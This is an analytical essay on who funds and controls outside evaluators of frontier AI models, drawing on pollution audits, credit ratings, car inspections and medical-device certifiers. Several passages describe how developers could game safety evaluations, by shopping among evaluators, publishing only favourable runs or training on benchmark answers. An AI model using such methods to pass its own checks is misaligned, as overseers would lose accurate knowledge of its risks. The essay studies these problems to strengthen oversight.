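*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture's business is helping other companies adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude could hurt Accenture too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole is large enough to lose Anthropic's money without much harm, though the loss might be harder on Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work. Accenture's operational independence from Anthropic is less clear, because it has built so much of its own programming around Claude.

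To its credit, Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government money would be a better way to fund evaluators, and that it was paying Accenture directly because no such arrangement existed yet. This is reasonable in the meantime, but it means that the biggest new source of money for outside evaluation is a company under evaluation and a firm it picked.

The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is vaguer about money. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes in some detail how outsiders can confirm a developer's results or test its claims by different methods, but it offers little on payment beyond a call for "sustainable funding models" and doesn't suggest who should pay. The Forum also admits, though its members had no obvious interest in saying so, that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, which can include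 mistakes in how the developer ran the original test. If so, some of the 68% of evaluations that developers ran themselves presumably contain mistakes that nobody has looked for.

Government testers don't need the developers' money, but they do answer to politicians. The American centre in the Commerce Department, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The White House might not welcome a finding that delayed a release if it had promised voters an AI boom, or might welcome one too much if it had fallen out with the developer. So far the concern is about who the staff report to, and it isn't evidence that anyone has changed a result.

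Outside evaluators tend to work in a hurry, whoever pays them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes them as typically short of time, technical information and access to the model. Evaluators have drawn up a standard called AEF-1 to set minimum conditions.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to rivals.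 Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the same story, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves new evaluators' reports, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

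The fear of leaks is reasonable, because a training method worth billions of dollars may fit in one paragraph. But an evaluator may need that same paragraph to explain why a model is or isn't dangerous. The proposed measures would also have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when their employer's staff are watching. And if evaluators can work at only one developer at a time, a small non-profit will have to choose which developers to leave unexamined.

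METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, relied on a compromise with the companies it evaluated. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote each company a private report. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control over the rest.

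Since October, six METR staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic, which has no veto over their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The first big result, published on 5 November, covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether the findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

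"No veto over conclusions" is therefore true but means less than it seems to. Readers get METR's verdict but have to take most of the reasoning on trust. METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have read it differently, and nobody outside can check. The right to describe the redactions is still very useful. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which they can't learn from a system card because it has no such list.

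METR has also used its freedom to disagree. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR replied, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access. This is encouraging, and it suggests that not every invited evaluator becomes a mouthpiece for the developer. But METR takes no fees, and Anthropic had publicly staked its reputation on welcoming scrutiny, so this single case is little evidence of how a paid firm would behave with a developer that had made no such promises.

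Kalkar and colleagues, who work at evaluation organisations themselves, worry that embedding will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal. They are right that developers set the terms. Even the clause that lets METR mention redactions exists because Anthropic agreed to it.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Disclosure rights matter for funding as well as for findings. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which formed the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owned these problems and had both the questions and the solutions, apart from a set of 50 held back for independent testing.

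Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark didn't know about the arrangement. After contributors and other researchers raised concerns, Epoch published the full terms.

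A developer that has the answers to a test can train its model on them, deliberately or carelessly, and raise the model's score without making it any better at mathematics. Having the answers isn't evidence that a developer did this. But other developers didn't have the answers, so a reader comparing OpenAI's score with a rival's needed to know that OpenAI had them.

Epoch defended the arrangement partly on the practical grounds that a benchmark of this quality is expensive, that it had approached several possible funders, and that OpenAI supplied technical expertise as well as money. Epoch also remained free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It conceded that it should have been more open with its contributors, since the contract hadn't prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions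 for the 50 held-back problems. This is a sound remedy for the most direct form of cheating, although a company could still hire people to solve the questions.

The permission clause seems worse than the funding because it let OpenAI decide when readers would find out that it had paid for the test. Only readers who know about the funding can make allowances for it or wait for someone else to repeat the result. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability and wasn't meant for deciding whether a model was safe to release. The same clause would do more damage in a contract to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

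Epoch promised to disclose future sponsorship and data access from the start, and it now publishes a list of its work for companies. The list shows three engagements with OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. Unlike the list of donations, it doesn't give amounts.

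## Why a checker paid by its client may report falsely

Suppose the outside firm in the Larkfield example finds the hole in the filter. It could report that the filter failed, or it could write that the filter held against "typical" attacks and mention the hole in an appendix. Larkfield would much prefer the second report, and a firm that depends on fees has to consider whether Larkfield will hire it again next year. METR has told Anthropic things that must have been unwelcome, but METR takes no fees from developers.

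If the firm cared only about money, a false pass would pay whenever

> (chance that an honest fail loses the client) × (value of keeping the client) > (chance of detection) × (penalty)

The left side is what honesty costs the firm on average, and the right side is what lying costs it.

If a developer called Larkfield pays its evaluator $2 million a year, and the evaluator keeps 20% as profit, the evaluator makes $400,000 a year from Larkfield. Future profit is worth less than profit today. If each year's profit is worth 0.9 times the previous year's, Larkfield is worth $4 million as a client ($400,000 + $360,000 + $324,000 and so on). A failing report that has a 50% chance of sending Larkfield to another evaluator therefore costs the firm $2 million on average. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, and the firm would then lose $20 million in fines and business, the expected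 penalty is only $1 million. On average, the firm would be $1 million better off giving the false pass.

| Change to the example | Cost of honesty | Expected penalty | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2m | $1m | False pass |
| Detection rises from 5% to 15% | $2m | $3m | Honest fail |
| Penalty doubles to $40m | $2m | $2m | Neither |
| Larkfield can't choose its evaluator | $0 | $1m | Honest fail |

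In the last row Larkfield may be just as angry about the report, but it can't take its money elsewhere.

An evaluator can be biased without weighing the gain from a false report against the penalty. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor settles each doubtful point in the client's favour and sincerely believes the result. A penalty won't do much to deter people who don't realise their reports are biased. If most bias is of this kind, weakening evaluators' ties to the client should help more than raising the penalty.

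The inequality also leaves out two temptations. An evaluator who already knows what the report will say can save money by skipping the tests, and a client can offer a bribe. Both mattered in the best experiment on the subject, which Duflo and her colleagues ran on factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is a heavily industrial state in western India. Farmers there sued the state government in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by one of the experiment's funders. In response, the High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and boiler chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator,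 the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had many safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to have relevant degrees and be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could disqualify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. It could also close a plant that polluted too much, or cut off its water and electricity.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the visits, samples and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. An auditor can charge less than the work costs by skipping some of the sampling and making up the readings. An honest auditor would have had to charge more for a report that the plant liked less. The Board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. The plants then sued to end the audits on the ground that the Board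 ignored them, and lost.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the Board and took every plant that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, 473 in all. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
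2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the backchecks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

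Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' own measurements at the same plants, under both systems.

The old system looked terrible. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, and put 73% of them in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Auditors had apparently picked numbers low enough to pass and high enough not to look suspicious. (Some plants were actually much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a standard passing number than to measure a very low one.)

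Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings at these plants were within the limit in the backchecks, but the auditors reported about 85%. The 29-percentage-point difference is the rate of false passes. Under the new system, the figures were about 62% and 67%, so the rate of false passes fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 percentage points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms joining the new scheme. The new system didn't end false reporting, though. For airborne particles, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, while the backchecks put 14% there.

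### Did the plants pollute less?

Plants under the new system did pollute less on average, but this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups of plants and found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall came almost entirely from water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also raise that group's average. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

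The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the clean-up happened at the dirtiest plants. This fits the Board's pattern of enforcement, which gave moderately dirty plants little to fear from an honest audit. When the Board found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or disconnections, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

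Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Four reforms in one bundle

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment could not measure how much of the improvement each part produced. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

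There is some weaker evidence about two of them, the accuracy bonus and the backchecks. The bonus started only in the second year. Auditors' reports of pollution at these plants had been drifting down as the plants got cleaner, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began. Reports from the other plants stayed flat. The timing suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, though something else could have changed at that moment. Audit firms that had just had a backcheck at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at such plants afterwards, probably because they had realised that someone might check those readings too.

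No comparable evidence isolates random assignment or the central pool, the parts AI evaluation reformers most often ask about. Duflo and colleagues argue, mostly from economic reasoning, that each part depends on the others. If you only raise the fee, auditors can keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. If you only add backchecks, auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency, because plants still hire them. If you assign auditors at random but leave the fee below the cost of sampling, they still can't afford to take samples. In the terms of the inequality, random assignment reduces what auditors lose by reporting honestly, backchecks increase what they lose by lying, and the higher fee removes an excuse for not doing the tests.

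I find this convincing as far as it goes, but it is an argument rather than a result.

Gujarat has found random assignment and set fees easier to keep than backchecks. The Board's leaders approved all three in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the officials can influence who goes where. The plants pay for their own audits again, at a fixed price, according to J-PAL. But 3ie found that in 2019 on-site backchecks still hadn't started, and officials were checking the reports at their desks. Nobody gave 3ie a reason, but it suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. A desk review would struggle to catch a made-up reading just below the limit. 3ie looked at who had adopted the reforms and didn't measure whether the audits had stayed accurate, so the 80% figure can't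 be assumed to hold for the scheme Gujarat actually runs.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme and changed nothing. In 2025 the central government required random assignment nationwide for a new system of environmental audits, in rules published in The Gazette of India. The rules leave the fees to later guidelines and bar auditors from checking a project to which they have sold other services.

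### When bond issuers began to pay

Gujarat's auditors were small firms with little to lose, whereas credit rating agencies are large and well known. The agencies are also a rare case where the payer changed while the job stayed the same. A rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, often for a rating of the same bond.

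*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out a general improvement in the bond market as the cause, because that should have raised both agencies' ratings.

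Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The rise occurred only where the conflict of interest was greater, among bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds whose issuers had more need of a better rating.

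Bonsall (2014) gives the main reply in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*. An agency under contract to an issuer can learn things that the issuer wouldn't tell an outsider, so S&P's ratings may have risen because S&P knew more. Bonsall found that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default.

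Both explanations may be partly right. Better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, unless S&P had previously rated issuers too low or issuers shared only their good news. It also doesn't obviously explain why the rise in ratings followed the fees. But an agency can get better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones while rating all of them slightly too high. The awkward implication for AI is that being paid by the developer may bias an evaluator but also get it access.

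Charging the reader instead of the client doesn't guarantee a neutral report either. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suits investors who want the yield but face stricter capital rules if the rating is low. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared Egan-Jones with two agencies paid by issuers. They found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, but Fitch was less strict. A company that has already built its products on Larkfield's model might prefer an evaluator who finds nothing wrong with it.

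### Does reputation keep paid checkers honest?

The usual defence of client-paid checking is that a checker depends on its reputation. If readers stop believing its reports, clients have no reason to buy them, so one exposed lie could put it out of business. Penn State quotes Bonsall, discussing a later study, as saying that rating agencies are "acting responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain".

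Suppose that every client is worth the same to a checker, and that being caught in a false report would lose it all of them. If there is a 50% chance that reporting a failure honestly will lose the client, the checker does better by being honest when the chance of detection is more than 50% divided by its number of clients. A laboratory with 1,000 clients should therefore stay honest if more than one lie in 2,000 is detected. For an evaluator with four clients, the chance of detection must be above one in eight.

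However, a checker can have one reputation among readers for accuracy and another among clients for leniency, and clients decide whom to hire. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used the backchecks to grade 17 of the auditors that Gujarat's plants had chosen. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the backchecks found, seven of them by more than chance would explain. The worst was off by one and a half standard deviations.

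But a few auditors reported accurately and stayed in business. They seem to have been paid more, and the regulator took fewer costly actions against their clients. Most likely, cleaner plants hired them to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. With only 17 auditors, the estimates are imprecise, and the difference in pay could be due to chance. If cleaner plants did hire them for this reason, a reputation for accuracy helps auditors attract clean plants, but dirty plants can still hire someone else.

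Arthur Andersen is the standard counterexample to the idea that reputation keeps an auditor honest. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with thousands of clients and a reputation built on strictness. It audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts in complicated partnerships. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had strong reason to protect its reputation.

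But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. For them the number of clients in the sum above was close to one, and they shared the risk to the firm's reputation with colleagues around the world. When a member of Andersen's own standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron's work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's clients left, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The market punished Andersen about as severely as it could, but the prospect of that punishment hadn't kept the audits honest.

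Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best counterexample. Manufacturers have paid it to test their products for more than a century, and its mark is still widely trusted. UL says many products fail their first test, so it evidently does give paying clients bad news.

UL has several advantages that Enron's auditors lacked:

- It has many thousands of clients, and few of them matter much to it.
- A failed test rarely ends the relationship. The manufacturer fixes the product and sends it back, and a rival laboratory would test it against much the same published standard.
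- Another laboratory can repeat the test on an identical toaster.
- Outsiders with their own reasons to care look over its shoulder. OSHA recognises and audits the laboratories that approve workplace equipment. Fire insurers backed UL when it began in Chicago in 1894, and they pay when a building burns down.

According to a blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood gains from every house that doesn't spread a fire, so it wants tests that prevent fires. The record of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) suggests that client-paid testing can stay respectable for a very long time under the right conditions, though it doesn't prove that UL's tests made products safer. Reputation helped UL because readers could find out if it was wrong.

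### What carries over to frontier AI

The same conflict of interest arises in AI auditing. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the main American proposals for licensing private verifiers, developers would typically choose and pay them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats a developer's choice of auditor as a source of risk in itself, even when the auditor is an outsider. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) identifies non-disclosure agreements and competition for work as further pressures on AI auditors, besides the fee.

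The 29% rate of false passes probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently skipped measurements, in a market where honest work cost more than the going price. Most of today's specialised AI evaluators have donors, and many of their staff took the job because they worry about the risks. But there is still reason for concern, because the same audit firms, in the same year, reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't hired them.

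Evaluators of frontier AI have very few potential clients. Gujarat's experiment had 473 plants and about 40 audit firms, so losing one client couldn't ruin an auditor. Only six companies signed the White House accord. An evaluator that lost one of them could lose a large part of its income, and the others would soon hear why. The small number of evaluators helps a little, because a developer has fewer alternatives. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to be a better check on auditors in concentrated markets, but add that American experience shows it isn't reliable even there without a regulator. A developer with no legal duty to hire an evaluator can also stop using one altogether.

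Random assignment is also weaker when there are only six developers and a handful of evaluators, because an evaluator that is strict with Larkfield this year can expect to be assigned to it again soon and will need its cooperation. The evaluator may also hope for a consulting contract, free use of Larkfield's models or early access to the next one. Gujarat's experiment left a similar incentive in place, since plants under the new system could still choose their own environmental consultants and often hired firms that also did audits. Among plants under the old system, 44% hired a consultant in 2010, and they paid more on average for the consultant than for an audit.

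The biggest difference between pollution audits in Gujarat and evaluations of AI models is that pollution is easier to measure. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later. Individual readings varied, but the researchers could average over many pollutants and visits, so a dishonest auditor stood out. For AI models, there is no agreed number for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Two competent teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at getting it to show its abilities, and the developer may have changed the model between tests. If their reports disagree, it will often be hard to tell whether anyone was dishonest. Paying evaluators a bonus for matching the second team might lead them to report whatever they expect everyone else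 to find.

The problem is worse for new products. In a theoretical model of rating agencies by the economists Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, ratings tend to be less accurate for new kinds of securities. Every frontier AI model is to some extent a new kind of product.

Suppose the chance of catching a false pass on Larkfield's filter is 2% instead of 5%. The penalty would have to reach $100 million to make honesty more profitable, and a small evaluator doesn't have that much to lose. When detection is this unlikely, taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer looks more promising than threatening the evaluator, because it reduces what the evaluator gains from a false pass. Duflo and colleagues would fairly object that without backchecks a client can undo random assignment by doing the evaluator favours.

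Some backchecks would still be affordable. A second team could re-mark the transcripts of an automated hacking test in a few days, or rerun the test if the developer had kept the same version of the model. But repeating forty hours of expert attacks or a month-long laboratory study of novices would cost about as much as it did the first time.

Someone also has to act on honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the Board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, and the plants that cleaned up were those most at risk of this penalty. If Larkfield's evaluator truthfully reports that the filter fails in six hours, but no authority can delay the release, Larkfield may do as little about it as a moderately polluting plant in Gujarat did.

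## Certifier shopping, regulator shopping and capture

A plant in Gujarat that disliked an honest audit could hire another firm the next year. The strength of this threat depended on how many rival firms would accept the plant as a client and how strict they were. So competition between auditors matters, as well as who pays them.

- **Certifier shopping** means choosing among certifiers for the one expected to give the most favourable result. Larkfield would be doing this if it sounded out four evaluators and hired the one that seemed easiest to satisfy.
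- **Regulator shopping** means choosing a jurisdiction or public authority for its leniency. Larkfield might seek approval from whichever state has the most relaxed officials.
- **Capture** is a lasting tilt of a checker towards the interests of those it checks, with or without a direct payment.

Capture can happen even where there is only one checker and companies cannot shop around. In a country with a single regulator for an industry, that regulator's officials may come to see everything from the industry's side. If they do, no rival authority will contradict them.

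Shopping, in which a client looks for the most favorable opinion on offer, also differs from *catering*, in which a checker softens its opinion to win or keep business. The two often occur together, because a checker whose clients shop around has a reason to cater, but they need different remedies. If Larkfield had to publish every evaluation it commissioned, it could no longer hide the bad ones, but each evaluator would still have a reason to cater because it would want Larkfield's business next year.

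### Shopping among honest checkers

Shopping can mislead the public even if no evaluator distorts a result. Suppose a competent, honest evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the hole in Larkfield's filter. If Larkfield hires one evaluator, that evaluator will probably find the hole. If it quietly hires five and publishes only the best report, the chance that at least one misses the hole is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Evaluators who use similar methods tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower. The published report would be accurate, but readers wouldn't know about the other four.

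AI developers have done something similar with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased variants there and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Every score on such a leaderboard depends partly on luck. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the variants' true level on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart.

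The Arena's operators disputed the size of the effect and said that pre-release testing was open to any developer. They also reasonably argued that a developer who tries many variants and releases the one people prefer may well be releasing a better model. But the score still exaggerates how much better it is, and the developer may release a different version from the one tested. The Llama 4 version that reached second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

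The same trick that works on a chat leaderboard would work on a safety test. Larkfield could send an evaluator ten versions of its filter and report only on the one that held. For a test of dangerous abilities, where it would want a low score, it could publish the run in which the model did worst. An outsider would struggle to tell whether this already happens. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant outsiders deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

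### A third agency starts rating bonds

Researchers can look for catering in corporate bond ratings with most shopping ruled out, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer can add a higher rating from a third agency, but it can't keep Moody's or S&P from publishing a low one.

Fitch, the third rating agency, issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P behaved as Fitch's share grew.

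Their ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. When that share went up by 14 percentage points, about one company in five moved up a step on the rating scale, for example from A− to A. When each company was compared only with itself over time, the figure was one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker. For ratings of individual bonds, the figure was about one in 17.

The ratings also became less informative. Companies with speculative ("junk") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, and only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Those figures come from one version of the analysis, but the ratings also tracked the bonds' market yields less closely where Fitch's share was high.

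Becker and Milbourn explain this mainly by reputation. A new rival reduces what an agency can expect to earn later from its good name, so the agency has less reason to disappoint a current client. In the inequality for a false pass, competition raises the chance that an honest fail will lose the client and reduces the future business the agency would lose if a false pass were exposed.

They tested some other explanations. Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown fastest, which is evidence against the idea that default was harder to predict there. Shopping didn't fit the pattern either. Bonds that Fitch rated had slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, which suggests that some issuers turned to Fitch after a disappointing rating, but that would not push up the ratings from the other two.

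The result is still in dispute. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the rise in corporate ratings and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Competition also seems to have improved the ratings of insurance companies. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that these ratings became more informative when S&P entered the market, where A.M. Best had been the single main agency for years. The bond evidence is therefore a reason to worry about competition between client-paid checkers, but it doesn't show that such competition always does harm.

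### Car inspections in New York

The evidence from car inspections is stronger. New York State requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. The price is fixed, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver who fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and a garage makes far more from repairs than from the test.

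In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised its pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra rival, roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times that effect.

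Crowded neighbourhoods might simply have cleaner cars, or mechanics who learn from one another. Several comparisons count against this:

- Some stations test only the vehicles of their own fleet, such as a city's police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 were easier to cheat on, because the rules let them pass with two of their self-checks incomplete instead of one. Each rival raised the pass rate of these older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on newer ones.
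- Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to switch garages, and competition made no clear difference to whether their cars passed.
- Stations in their first year responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established ones. Most new stations closed within two years, so they badly needed customers.

This is mostly catering, although garages cater to drivers because drivers can shop around. It happened under a fairly serious licensing system. In 2010 the state audited stations nearly 7,000 times, sometimes undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

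The most useful comparison for AI is between older and newer cars. A slightly stricter rule on what counted as a valid test seems to have removed nearly all the extra leniency that competition produced. Frontier model tests leave evaluators far more room for judgement than a plug-in car test does, so competition could do more damage to AI evaluation.

### Fourteen certifiers and a fictitious hip

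In the European Union, a manufacturer of hip implants needs a certificate from a "notified body", a certifier designated by a national government. In 2012 there were more than 70 notified bodies, and a certificate from any one allowed a manufacturer to sell throughout the European market. The manufacturer picks the notified body, pays it and assembles the evidence. *From embodiment to evidence* points out that this evidence need not be made public.

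In 2012, undercover reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph made up a fictitious all-metal hip implant, the Changi TMH. They based it on an implant that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons, and wrote in its file that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They then approached 14 notified bodies in five countries. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) contains the BMJ's summary.

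The certifiers competed on price, speed and promised success rates. Their quotes ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. A Hungarian certifier said that its clients rarely if ever failed. An official at a Czech certifier said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and later maintained that it acted in full accordance with the law. A Slovak certifier offered to "cross the line" by advising on the submission it would judge. According to the BMJ, the implant passed as having an acceptable design.

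Some of the help was for marketing. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that staff at one notified body in Budapest explained how a Chinese hip implant could reach patients under a European company's name. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul about a European licence. One of three linked companies there certified devices, and the other two sold advice to the manufacturers.

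European law already forbade a manufacturer to apply to several notified bodies at once, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk. But a manufacturer may learn all it needs to know from quotes and sales talk before it applies, and the ban is hard to enforce if nobody records which manufacturers applied to which bodies.

An undercover operation like this shows what certifiers were willing to offer, but not how often dangerous implants were approved, and the journalists reported the most alarming conversations. A few certifiers did say they would insist on a clinical study. But a manufacturer with a defective hip implant only has to find one lax certifier. Governments later designated fewer notified bodies under stricter rules.

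### Choosing the regulator

Public authorities don't usually depend on any one company for their income, but they can still differ in strictness. American banks provide unusually clean evidence of this, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule and give the same kind of confidential score from 1 to 5. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. They also found that more banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

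These banks couldn't choose their next supervisor, so the study measures the difference between supervisors that gives banks a reason to shop, not shopping itself. A bank can shop for a supervisor by changing its charter. Countrywide, then one of America's largest mortgage lenders, changed its charter in 2007 and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Critics thought Countrywide wanted a gentler regulator, though a bank can have other reasons for switching. Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America the next year, and Congress abolished the Office in 2010.

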